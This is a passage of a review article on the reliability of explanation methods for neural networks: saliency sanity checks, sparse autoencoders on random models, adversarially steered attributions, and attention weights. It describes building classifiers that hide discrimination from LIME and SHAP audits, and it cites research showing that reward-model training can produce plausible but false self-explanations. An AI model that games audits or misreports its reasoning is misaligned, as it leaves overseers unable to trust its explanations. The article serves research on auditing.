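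In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024), Hedström, Weber and colleagues tried to repair the test in two ways. One version randomizes the network from the bottom up and averages the maps over 50 slightly altered copies of the input, which removes much of the noise. Gradient-based methods did worse under this version. The gap between the best and worst methods narrowed only a little, from about 0.50 to 0.46 in SSIM on one network and from 0.38 to 0.34 on another.

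The other version does not compare maps with each other. It measures how disordered a map's scores are, using their entropy $\xi$, and computes the relative increase when every weight becomes random:

$$\frac{\xi(\hat{e})-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

where $e$ is the original map and $\hat{e}$ the map for the random network. Ten methods took this test on four combinations of network and data, and none was consistently the best. Even with fully random weights, no method's scores became as disordered as random numbers.

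The basic logic of the 2018 test still holds despite these objections, because a method that never responds to the weights cannot explain what the model learned. The test's ranking of methods is much less reliable, since a method may pass only because it is noisy or fail only because the picture had one object in it.

### The test on text classifiers

Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) adapted the test to language in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*. They trained four pretrained text encoders, including BERT and RoBERTa, on each of four datasets, which gave 16 classifiers. In each classifier, the encoder turns the text into numbers, and a few layers on top choose the label. In the untrained-model test, they randomized only those top layers and kept the trained encoder. In the different-initializations test, they trained a second classifier the same way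 but started its top layers from different random values.

They then compared the top quarter of tokens in two explanations of the same text. The overlap is the number of tokens in both lists divided by the number in either, so unrelated rankings would score about 14%. The averages over the 16 classifiers were:

| Method | Two trained classifiers | Trained classifier and version with random top layers |
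|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated Gradients | 56% | 50% |
| KernelSHAP | 65% | 29% |

A method's explanations should have been much more similar for two classifiers that gave the same label than for a trained classifier and one with partly randomized weights. Only KernelSHAP's explanations clearly showed this difference.

The result is weaker evidence against gradient methods than it looks. Most of what the classifier had learned was still in the encoder, so Binder and colleagues' argument about intact lower layers applies. Zafar and colleagues also reduced each token's gradients to a length, which has no sign, and in the 2018 experiments mainly the signs changed. They suggested randomizing the pretrained part of the model as a next step.

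They also deleted tokens in order of importance and recorded how many they had to remove before the label changed. Even on the partly random classifiers, every method's order changed the label after fewer deletions than a random order did. With BERT on short film-review sentences, KernelSHAP needed about half as many deletions as a random order. They counted these results as failures, but a classifier with random top layers still responds to some words more than others, and a faithful method should find those words. The results do show that beating a random order is no evidence that an explanation reflects something the classifier learned.

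The differences between the two trained classifiers may also be real, since equally good models can rely on different words when several carry the same information. This doesn't help a customer who gets different reasons for the same decision depending on which copy of the model the company deployed.

Scoring whole sentences instead of tokens gave better results in *More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021). The paper compared the highest-scoring quarter of a film review's sentences for a trained BERT classifier and for versions with partly randomized weights. In almost half the cases, the two quarters had no sentence in common, which is roughly what unrelated rankings would give for a review of eight sentences.

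### Sparse autoencoders and how researchers score them

The closest experiments on generative models concern a newer kind of explanation, which describes a model's internal activations instead of scoring its input. As a language model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers. A single number in that list usually responds to many unrelated things, so people can't easily interpret it. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that rewrites the list as a combination of a few active features:

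$$x \approx b + \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j\, d_j$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations and $b$ is a constant. The autoencoder's encoder calculates $z_j$, how active feature $j$ is, and its decoder supplies $d_j$, the direction that the feature adds to the activations. "Feature" here means one of these directions, not a part of the input. There are many more features than activations, but training forces nearly all the $z_j$ to be zero for any one token. For a layer with 2,304 activations, an autoencoder might have 73,728 features, with 160 active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature has one meaning, such as legal terminology.

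Nobody can interpret tens of thousands of features by hand, so researchers collect the texts on which each feature is most active and ask a language model to describe what those texts have in common. They then score the description by how accurately a language model can use it to predict where the feature is active in other texts. A high score shows that the description fits the feature, but not that the feature reflects anything the model under study learned in training.

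### Autoencoders on random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the 2018 idea to this method in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They randomized Pythia base models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, then trained an ordinary autoencoder on each model's activations. In one version, they drew all the weights at random but matched the average and spread of each trained weight matrix. In another, they did the same but kept the trained token embeddings. They also used the Pythia models before any training.

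As a control, they kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise at every occurrence. The word "small", for example, had a different embedding each time it appeared, so no feature could reliably respond to it. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and used the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to write and test the descriptions.

For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped across the layers, while the control scored near chance. For the smallest models, the randomized versions scored lower than the trained ones, and this gap narrowed as the models grew. The randomized versions were also closer to the trained model than to the control on measures of how accurately the autoencoder reproduced the activations.

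The examples suggest why the random models scored so well. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one feature was active on "trainers" in a text about tennis lessons, a report on medical simulators and an advertisement for running shoes. In a randomized version, another was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Such features are easy to describe and predict, but they depend on the token regardless of its meaning.

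To measure this difference, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activity that falls on token $t$. The entropy $H$ is zero if the feature is active on only one token. In the trained models it rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the randomized models it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. The control had high entropy throughout, but its descriptions were poor. Only the trained model had features that were active on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions.

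High entropy alone therefore does not indicate a meaningful feature, and the researchers call their measure preliminary. But the measure does show a difference between the trained and random models that the average description score did not reflect.

A random network can produce describable features because it preserves the information in its input. Any one word is absent from most texts, so word occurrences are already sparse. Multiplying embeddings by a random matrix moves them, but every occurrence of a word still ends up in the same place. Heap and colleagues also found in small simulations that random layers may make activations look sparser than the input. They leave open which effect matters more in language models.

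### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized part of the explanation tool rather than the language model. They trained autoencoders on activations from two open language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, while holding some of the autoencoders' weights at random values. This tests how much an autoencoder's score depends on learning the right features, whereas Heap and colleagues tested how much it depends on the language model having learned anything.

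One baseline fixed the decoder's directions at random values. Another let the directions change during training but kept their cosine similarity to their random starting directions at 0.8 or higher. A third fixed the encoder's weights at random values, so the autoencoder could learn only the decoder's directions and a threshold for each feature.

The main comparison uses the best baseline for each measure. On interpretability, the best baseline scored 0.87 and a fully trained autoencoder scored 0.90. On probing, which tests whether a single feature can identify a concept such as positive sentiment, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72. The editing test swaps features between, say, "Paris" and "Tokyo", and checks that the model's output now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. On this test, the best baseline scored 0.73 and the fully trained autoencoder 0.72.

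No single baseline achieved all of these scores. The results for one autoencoder design on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B were:

| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random values | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random values | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

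Variance explained measures how well the autoencoder reproduces the activations, with 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for always returning the average. Guessing scores 0.50 on probing. Across both models and all layers tested, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing, and 20 of 30 for editing. Training the whole autoencoder therefore helps, though often by less than one might expect.

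The baselines were also less random than their names suggest. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its random start and still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a real feature. When the researchers raised the minimum similarity with the random start to 0.95, which limits similarity with a real feature to about 0.3, the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64. Partial learning of directions therefore probably doesn't fully explain the baselines' results.

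The interpretability score needs a similar qualification because it depends on when a feature is active. The encoder determines this, and both versions with a restricted decoder had fully trained encoders. With a random encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

### A test with known features

The correct features of a real language model are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from known ones. They combined 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each autoencoder the same number of features to learn as there were directions. They counted a direction as recovered if any learned feature had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

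When all directions were equally common, three of the four autoencoder designs explained about two thirds of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. One of them, BatchTopK, found 3 out of 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9%. TopK keeps a fixed number of active features for every input, while BatchTopK enforces the limit only on average over a batch. The researchers suggest that the stricter limit allows fewer alternative solutions.

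They then made some directions much more common than others, as they seem to be in real models. All four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce activations fairly well without finding most of the features that generated them.

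TopK's advantage did not appear on real activations, where versions with random parts again scored nearly as well as fully trained ones. The advantage reappeared on a separate artificial benchmark with correlated features. The artificial data may be easier for TopK than a language model's activations are, or the scores used on real models may not reflect its advantage.

### Replies in defense of sparse autoencoders

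Some earlier work on sparse autoencoders found clear differences between trained and random models. According to Heap and colleagues, Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that description scores distinguished trained single-layer models from random ones. Karvonen and colleagues found in 2024 that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs from language because a useful concept like a knight fork need not be rare, so the input has no sparse pattern for a random network to pass on.

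A defender of autoencoders could also argue that they described the random models correctly. If a random network keeps "trainers" distinct from other words, a feature for "trainers" describes the network accurately. The mistake would be to treat a high score as proof of learned computation. Heap and colleagues largely agree, and say their results do not show that autoencoders fail on trained models.

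Another possible reply is that features work in groups, so testing them one at a time is unfair. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the probing test with the five best features for each concept. Fully trained autoencoders then beat the best baseline by 3.0% to 7.9%, which they consider too small a gap to support this reply. They too describe their paper as a criticism of how people evaluate autoencoders, not a rejection of the method. Whether autoencoders help people find faults in a model is a separate question.

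### Random networks as a statistical null

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats these results as one symptom of a wider statistical problem. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so some came out positive by chance.

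The paper reproduces the effect with a BERT model whose weights were completely random and 300 sentences from film reviews. Many of the model's internal activity patterns correlated, at the usual 5% threshold, with whether the sentence was positive or negative. A standard correction for multiple comparisons would remove most of these correlations. A simple classifier trained on the random model's activations also predicted sentiment better than chance, and the correction does not remove that result. The words of the review could still be recovered from the activations, so the classifier could learn from them.

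The proposed remedy is to require that a probe or an autoencoder do better on the trained model than on networks with the same architecture and random weights, because beating chance is too easy. Suppose a probe reaches 70% accuracy on a trained model, and probes on 10 of 99 randomized copies do at least as well. Counting the trained model, 11 of the 100 networks reach 70%, so the $p$-value is 0.11, which is weak evidence that training mattered. When the paper applied a test of this kind to probing, some apparent discoveries disappeared and the remaining effects shrank substantially.

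Instead of randomizing all the weights, researchers can randomize a single block to test whether a result depends on it, or use a partly trained copy to find out when in training the result appeared. They can also keep the trained embeddings and randomize the rest, as Heap and colleagues did in one version, to test whether the information was already in the embeddings.

The proposal avoids a weakness of the 2018 test, which counts any change in a map in a method's favor, even if the change is noise. It compares trained and random models on a score that researchers already use as evidence, so added noise is unlikely to help a method pass. But passing does not establish that an explanation is faithful. The paper calls the comparison a low bar, since several incompatible explanations may all fit a trained model better than a random one.

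### What a direct test on a chatbot would need

The original experiment would need some changes to work on a chatbot. A language model with random weights writes gibberish, so researchers would have to keep the original answer fixed and attribute its probability under both the trained and the random weights. Language models also have skip connections around every layer, so randomizing one layer may change little, for the reason Binder and colleagues gave. Signed scores and full randomization would make the result easier to interpret. Prompts with irrelevant sentences, like the math problems Walker and Ewetz used, would also help, because a trained model should ignore those sentences and a random model hasn't learned to.

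### Verdicts

The finding that a method can produce convincing explanations of a model with random weights **holds in changed form**. The evidence is analogous because Heap and colleagues tested feature descriptions from sparse autoencoders, not saliency maps. They studied base models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and the random models came closest to the trained ones at the largest size. Korznikov and colleagues' results add a reason to distrust the usual scores, but they do not bear directly on this finding because the language models they used kept their trained weights.

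The finding is **not tested** for token attributions in instruction-tuned models. We searched and found no published study that randomized such a model's weights and compared its attributions before and after. The evidence from text classifiers is a poor substitute because Zafar and colleagues did not randomize the encoder's weights.

The shuffled-label finding is also **not tested**, as the search found no version of that experiment on a generative model.

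## Changing an explanation without changing the output

Randomizing the weights shows whether an explanation changes when the model does. Researchers have also tested whether an explanation can change while the output stays the same. Someone who controls only the input can alter it slightly to change the saliency map without changing the label. A model's owner can build it so that popular explanation methods give a false account of its decisions. Instability and deception should be assessed separately, because making explanations more stable would not stop a dishonest owner.

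### Small changes to an image

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) took 512 photographs that the image classifier SqueezeNet labeled correctly. They made saliency maps with plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, then altered each photograph to change its map. In their main examples, no pixel value could change by more than 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, and the label had to stay the same.

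Their program made up to 300 small adjustments to the image, each in the direction that changed the map most. It could lower the scores of the top-ranked pixels, move the map's center as far as possible, or concentrate the scores in a chosen region. In a photograph of a truck, the adjustments moved the highlighting to a cloud above the truck, and the network still labeled the picture "trailer truck". Similar changes also altered which training images appeared most influential.

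Even with random noise of the same size, fewer than 30% of the top 1,000 pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average. But the overall shape of the maps mostly survived, so the visible change was smaller than that figure suggests. The deliberate changes did much more damage, and Integrated Gradients was the most robust to them.

Ghorbani and colleagues trace part of the problem to the number of pixels. Suppose a model's score is $g(w \cdot x)$, where $w$ holds one weight per input and $g$ is a curve. A small change $\delta$ to the input alters every gradient score by the proportion

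$$\frac{(w \cdot \delta)\, g''(w \cdot x)}{g'(w \cdot x)}$$

If every input moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, $w \cdot \delta$ equals $\epsilon$ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. If the weights are equal and the vector $w$ has length 1, that sum is 10 for 100 inputs and about 390 for 150,000, roughly the number in a small color photograph. Many invisible changes can therefore add up to a large one. In this simple model they would also change the output, but in deeper networks the direction that most changes the map can be almost perpendicular to the direction that most changes the prediction.

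### Steering the map to a chosen picture

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and chose the map they wanted. They adjusted the altered image $x_{adv}$ to minimize

$$\|h(x_{adv}) - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|g(x_{adv}) - g(x)\|^2$$

Here $h$ gives the saliency map, $h^t$ is the target map, and $g$ gives the network's scores for all labels. The first term pulls the map towards the target. The second term, weighted by $\gamma$, keeps the scores close to those for the original image $x$.

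They tested six explanation methods on 100 images each, using the classifier VGG-16. They altered each image so that its explanation map resembled the map of another, randomly chosen image. For example, a photograph of a dog got the map of a photograph of a cat. The altered images looked almost identical to the originals, every label stayed the same, and the classifier's scores typically changed by about 0.001. Three other network designs gave comparable results.

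The proposed cause is geometric. Images that receive the same score form a surface in the space of possible images, and the gradient at each image is perpendicular to that surface. Where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it can greatly change the gradient's direction. The function $\max(a,b)$ has such a bend. Its output is 1 at both (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1), but the gradient gives all the credit to $a$ at the first point and to $b$ at the second.

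Many networks contain a large number of similar kinks because their units set negative values to zero. Dombrowski and colleagues replaced this operation with a rounded version, softplus, and proved a limit on how far the gradient's direction $h$ can turn between two images $p$ and $p_0$ with the same score:

$$\|h(p)-h(p_0)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\, d(p,p_0) \le \beta C\, d(p,p_0)$$

$\lambda_{\max}$ is the surface's largest curvature nearby, $d$ is the distance along the surface, and $C$ depends on the weights. A smaller $\beta$ makes the kinks rounder. When the max function is rounded with $\beta = 1$, the gradient with respect to $a$ is 0.5025 at one of the two points and 0.4975 at the other, so the explanation hardly changes.

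In the experiments, smoothing the network only while computing the explanation recovered the original maps for all six methods. An attacker who knew about the smoothing could still attack, but with less success. However, the map then describes the smoothed network, which differs slightly from the one that made the decision.

It is debatable whether any of this counts against the explanation methods. Ghorbani and colleagues say it does not, because a gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at each image and the network itself is fragile. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats the manipulated maps as evidence that several incompatible explanations can fit the same behavior. The first view seems right for plain gradients, as the max function shows. But a doctor choosing where to take a biopsy needs an answer that does not depend on invisible differences between scans,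 and a correct gradient may not provide one.

### Shifting every input by a constant

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, changed the input and the network together so that the changes canceled out. They trained a network on handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 for black to 1 for white. A second network received the same pictures with 1 subtracted from every pixel. They kept the weights and adjusted only the biases, the constants added in the first layer:

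$$b_2 = b_1 - w \cdot m$$

where $m$ is the shift, here −1 for every pixel. The two networks then give identical outputs for every picture.

Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation gave identical maps for both networks, but gradient × input did not, because a white pixel had changed from 1 to 0 and its score therefore became zero. Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline also gave different maps, because zero represented black for one network and white for the other. Using a black picture as the baseline for both networks removed the difference for this shift, but not when the researchers added a checkerboard pattern. They also designed a shift that made a hand-drawn cat appear in the explanation of a digit.

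The cat in the explanation makes the result look worse than it is. The experiment changes the network as well as the input, and comparing a digit with a white picture is a different question from comparing it with a black one. Still, the same algebra applies to language models. Adding a fixed vector to every token's embedding and subtracting it again inside the model would leave all the outputs unchanged, but the all-zero baseline would then represent a different input. The error would be less visible in a list of word scores than in a picture, and Kindermans and colleagues warned that such errors would be harder to catch in language models.

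### A classifier built to look harmless

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, considered a company that wants to deploy a discriminatory classifier but must let regulators query it. They built classifiers that decided only by race or, for loan applicants, by sex. They then hid each one inside a larger program:

$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like a real record} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

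Here $f$ is the discriminatory classifier, and $\psi$ is a harmless rule that uses a decoy feature, such as a made-up feature unrelated to race.

The program works because LIME and SHAP query it with records of people who do not exist. LIME adds random noise to a record, which can produce a defendant with 2.4 previous convictions. SHAP replaces some of a person's features with values typical of other people, which can produce a combination that no real person has. An ordinary classifier trained on real and altered records learned to tell them apart. The program therefore applies the discriminatory rule to real people and the harmless rule to most of the records that LIME and SHAP test. For one defendant, LIME's weight for race went from −0.42 to 0 and its weight for the decoy from 0 to 0.42.

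| Dataset | LIME's top feature became the decoy | SHAP's top feature was no longer race or sex | Decisions unchanged in the version built to fool SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The versions built to fool LIME made the same decisions as the original classifiers on all the test records, but the versions built to fool SHAP made different decisions on some. Where the decisions differed, the program must have used the harmless rule, so SHAP correctly indicated that race or sex had not determined them. SHAP was also harder to fool when the harmless rule combined two decoys. Race then still ranked first for 33% of COMPAS records and 29% of records in Communities and Crime, a dataset about American communities.

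This kind of deception is possible because real data determine a model's behavior only on realistic inputs. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) extends the argument to gradients. Suppose features $a$ and $b$ are equal in every real record and a model returns $a$. Its owner could replace the model with one that returns $(1-k)a + kb$, which gives the same output on every real record. The gradients are now $1-k$ for $a$ and $k$ for $b$, so the owner can choose how much credit each feature gets.

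An auditor can check an explanation using real records instead of invented ones. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) repeated the attack on the same three datasets and tested a measure called AXE. AXE takes the feature that an explanation ranks highest, finds real records with similar values of that feature, and checks whether the model's decisions on them predict its decision on the record being explained. It scored the correct explanation above the false ones in all ten comparisons. Two older measures, which alter features and record how much the output changes, failed in half of their tests because the program could recognize their altered records too.

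AXE would probably work less well if the decoy were closely correlated with race, because the decoy would then predict the decisions almost as accurately as race does. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argue that no method that explains a finished model from outside can certify that the model's reasoning is fair, and AXE's success in catching one known attack does not refute their argument.

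People are unlikely to notice the deception without help. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) altered the explanations themselves to push participants towards biased decisions about matters such as income and reoffending. The altered explanations swayed the participants, who generally noticed nothing wrong.

### When has a written answer stayed the same?

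A classifier's output has stayed the same if its label, or its full list of scores, has not changed. Researchers who study written answers have to choose a definition:

- Requiring identical text is strict, since it counts a harmless synonym as a change.
- Requiring the same most likely next token is loose, since that token's probability could fall from 0.9 to 0.4.
- Requiring the same meaning needs a person or another model to judge it, and either can be wrong.

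Researchers can also keep the original answer and recompute its probability under the new prompt. Nguyen points out that this measures something different from letting the model write a new answer. If the model does write a new answer, a fair test also needs repeated runs of the original prompt, because sampling alone can change the answer.

Words can't be changed invisibly, and rewording a prompt often affects the model's answer. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) reviews studies in which paraphrasing a political statement changed a model's response, sometimes from agreement to disagreement. Larger models were generally more robust, but they were still affected. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites experiments in which asking a model for an explanation made its answers less accurate.

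Many studies will discard prompts whose answers changed. That is reasonable, but it keeps only the prompts on which the model was most robust, and explanations may be more stable for those than for the rest.

### Paraphrased and repeated passages

Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues ran the most direct test on generated text in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026). They gave GPT-2 reading-comprehension questions and divided each prompt into units, such as the instruction, the passage or the question. They then duplicated, paraphrased or reordered units, and compared attributions only if the answer or the most likely next token stayed the same.

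On 20 questions, the rankings before and after the change had an average correlation of 0.81 for a method that deletes one unit at a time and 0.68 for attention weights, so the rankings shifted moderately. The deletion method may look more stable than it is, because removing the question ruins the answer whatever the passages contain. In one example, the question received 92% of the credit. A method that nearly always ranks the question first will seem consistent even if it reveals little about the passages.

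Repetition causes a separate problem. Deleting one unit at a time gives both copies of an essential passage a score of zero, as it does with tied web sources. Sengupta and colleagues propose a method called RISE, which scores each unit by the information it adds about the output once all the other units are known:

$$I(C_i;\, T \mid C_{\setminus i})$$

where $C_i$ is the unit, $C_{\setminus i}$ is the rest of the prompt and $T$ is the output. They say that RISE credits the useful information once and ignores the repeat. But by their own proof, two identical passages both score zero, just as they do under deletion. This also contradicts their claim that adding a redundant passage leaves the other units' scores unchanged.

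The study is useful evidence that rewording and repetition affect attributions, but weak evidence that RISE fixes the problem. RISE's average rank correlation is 0.31 in the main comparison but between 0.69 and 0.74 in a breakdown by type of change. In a separate test on 30 examples, its scores are identical to those of the deletion method.

Pramanik and colleagues ran a test closer to the random-noise test on images. They added noise to token embeddings in a newer model, Phi-3 medium, and measured how much each token's score varied. Their own method, HETA, gave the most stable scores, both in this test and when they switched sentences between active and passive voice. The comparison suggests that the choice of method affects stability, though it would be more convincing if it came from researchers who had not designed HETA.

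Conversations with chatbots show a larger effect. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) tests a method that scores how much each turn of a conversation contributed to a safety failure. After the researchers paraphrased the user's turns, the new scores had an average correlation of only 0.42 with the old ones. In conversations with no marked evidence, the rate at which the method flagged turns as responsible hardly changed, from 26.6% to 27.0%. The researchers kept the assistant's original replies, although the assistant might well have replied differently to the new wording.

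Text classifiers have the same weakness. *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026) found that paraphrasing film reviews made SHAP explanations of BERT slightly but significantly less stable, even when the predicted label stayed the same.

### Self-explanations under rewording and repetition

A model's explanation of its own answer can also vary from one request to the next. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) measures this by asking a model for three ranked reasons for a decision, repeating the request, and counting how many positions in the list change. In 12 of the 13 prompts it compares, the model names the reasons in its own words, which makes the count harder to interpret because "income" in one list and "earnings" in the next may be the same reason.

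*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) tested four commercial models, GPT-5.1, Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. The models rated how aversive they found a task, and could call a tool named "reset_state" that added text to the conversation but did not change the task. After the call, Opus 4.5's average rating fell from 4.00 to 2.55 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 4.66 to 3.14. GPT-5.1's fell much less, from 2.08 to 1.72. All four models' ratings were still below their starting levels five calls later.

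The paper concludes that the reports follow the wording of the conversation rather than the model's state. The objection to the image experiments applies here too. The added text is part of the model's input, so it changes the internal activations, and a faithful report might change with them. The ratings also describe a supposed state rather than the reasons for an answer, so they are only indirect evidence about explanations of decisions.

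### Could a chatbot's owner do the same?

Two searches of preprints found no attempt to repeat Slack and colleagues' deception on an instruction-tuned model, though nothing obvious prevents it. LIME deletes words at random, so a filter could easily spot the broken sentences and send them to a harmless model. *LIME-LLM* (2026) uses a language model to fill the gaps with fluent text to get more accurate attributions. Fluent queries should also be harder for a dishonest model owner to detect.

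An owner can change a self-explanation more simply, by training or instructing the chatbot to give respectable reasons. Misleading reasons can also arise by accident. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (2025) studies training in which a second model, the reward model, scores an answer together with its explanation. The reward model has no access to how the chatbot reached the answer, so a false explanation can earn a high score by sounding appropriate. The paper shows that ordinary training can produce misleading explanations, but it does not test whether an owner can make LIME or SHAP report a false reason.

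### Verdicts

The finding that an explanation can change while the output stays the same **holds in changed form**. Attributions for generated text shift moderately to greatly when researchers paraphrase, repeat or reorder parts of a prompt, but these changes to the prompt are visible. The strictest evidence comes from GPT-2, a small base model. The evidence from chatbots is less direct because researchers held the replies fixed or studied self-reports. Dombrowski and colleagues steered attributions for images towards a chosen target, but none of these studies did so for text, and none tested reasoning traces.

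Slack and colleagues showed that an owner can build a discriminatory tabular classifier whose LIME and SHAP explanations look harmless. The finding still holds for those classifiers, but it is **not tested** on instruction-tuned models.

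## Attention weights as explanations

LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients need extra computation to explain an output, whereas the model calculates attention weights anyway. Each weight determines how much of the information stored at one word goes into the model's next step. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so they look like percentages of importance. Researchers often displayed them as heat maps to show why a model had made a decision.

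### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested the use of attention weights as explanations on bidirectional LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text word by word in both directions. Such a network produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each word. An attention mechanism gives each hidden state a weight, and a final layer turns the weighted average into a prediction. The tasks included classifying film reviews, news and hospital records, and answering questions.

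Jain and Wallace first compared attention weights with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word. Their measure, Kendall's τ, is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Average correlations with gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47. For full film reviews the average was 0.37, so the rankings agreed on a little over two thirds of word pairs, compared with half for random rankings. In a simpler network that processed each word separately, the averages ranged from 0.48 to 0.84. Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent network's hidden states caused the difference. The hidden state for "was" can also contain information about "waste", so the weight on that state doesn't apply to "was" alone.

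Jain and Wallace found that gradients and deletion generally agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either, though they did not treat gradients as ground truth.

The researchers then changed the attention weights and left the rest of the network alone. One negative film review included the words "what a waste of time", and the original weights highlighted "waste". They found other weights that highlighted "was" instead and gave the same prediction, a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. Randomly shuffling the weights typically changed that prediction by only 0.006. For many texts in every dataset, a systematic search found very different weights that kept predictions within 0.01 of the original for classification and 0.05 for question answering. The main exception was the records of patients whom the network classified as diabetic. A few words in these records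 were decisive, and moving attention away from those words changed the prediction.

### The reply from Wiegreffe and Pinter

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to choosing new weights freely for each text. A trained network computes its attention weights using parameters it learned jointly with the rest of its parameters. Jain and Wallace instead set their alternative weights directly, so they had not shown that any single network would produce them.

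Such freedom makes alternatives easy to find when there are only two labels. The prediction is

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Bigl(\sum_t \alpha_t\,(\theta \cdot h_t)\Bigr)$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the weight on word $t$, $h_t$ is its hidden state, $\theta$ holds the final layer's parameters, and $\sigma$ converts the total into a probability. Each word therefore contributes a single number, $\theta \cdot h_t$. Suppose three words contribute −6, −5 and −4. Putting all the weight on the middle word gives −5, and so does splitting it between the other two or dividing it equally among all three. The heat maps differ, but the probability is 0.007 each time. An average film review in the dataset has 179 tokens, which allows far more combinations.

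Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. The simplest gives every word equal weight and checks whether the classifier gets worse. On two news datasets, F1 scores (which combine precision and recall, with 1 as perfect) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. Swapping attention weights on these datasets reveals little, because the network barely needs them. Another test retrains the network from different random starting values to see how much its attention normally varies. Attention varied considerably for patients without diabetes, so Jain and Wallace's large differences for that group are less impressive.

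To test one network against another, they trained an adversary to imitate the original's predictions while using different attention. For each text, training minimized

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

The first term measures the difference between the predictions of the adversary $a$ and the original $b$, and the second measures the difference between their attention weights. A larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on making the attention differ than on matching the predictions. The adversaries succeeded on all four remaining datasets, with F1 scores about equal to the originals'. However, changing the attention reduced the match between their predictions and the originals' more than Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search had suggested.

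The remaining test gives attention weights to a simple model that sees each word without its context. If the weights mark informative words, they should help this model classify the text. Its F1 scores were:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
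| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights are not arbitrary, since they helped the simple model more than weights it learned itself. This shows that they mark words useful for the task, but not that the LSTM relied on those words. The film-review adversary scored 0.905, although its weights were poor guides for the simple model. Its heat map would mislead a user about an accurate classifier. Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that their results should worry anyone who wants one faithful explanation from attention, but defended using attention for plausible explanations.

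The result also seems to depend on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that similar adversaries, trained for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another, did not learn attention weights that differed much from the original model's.

### From one set of weights to hundreds

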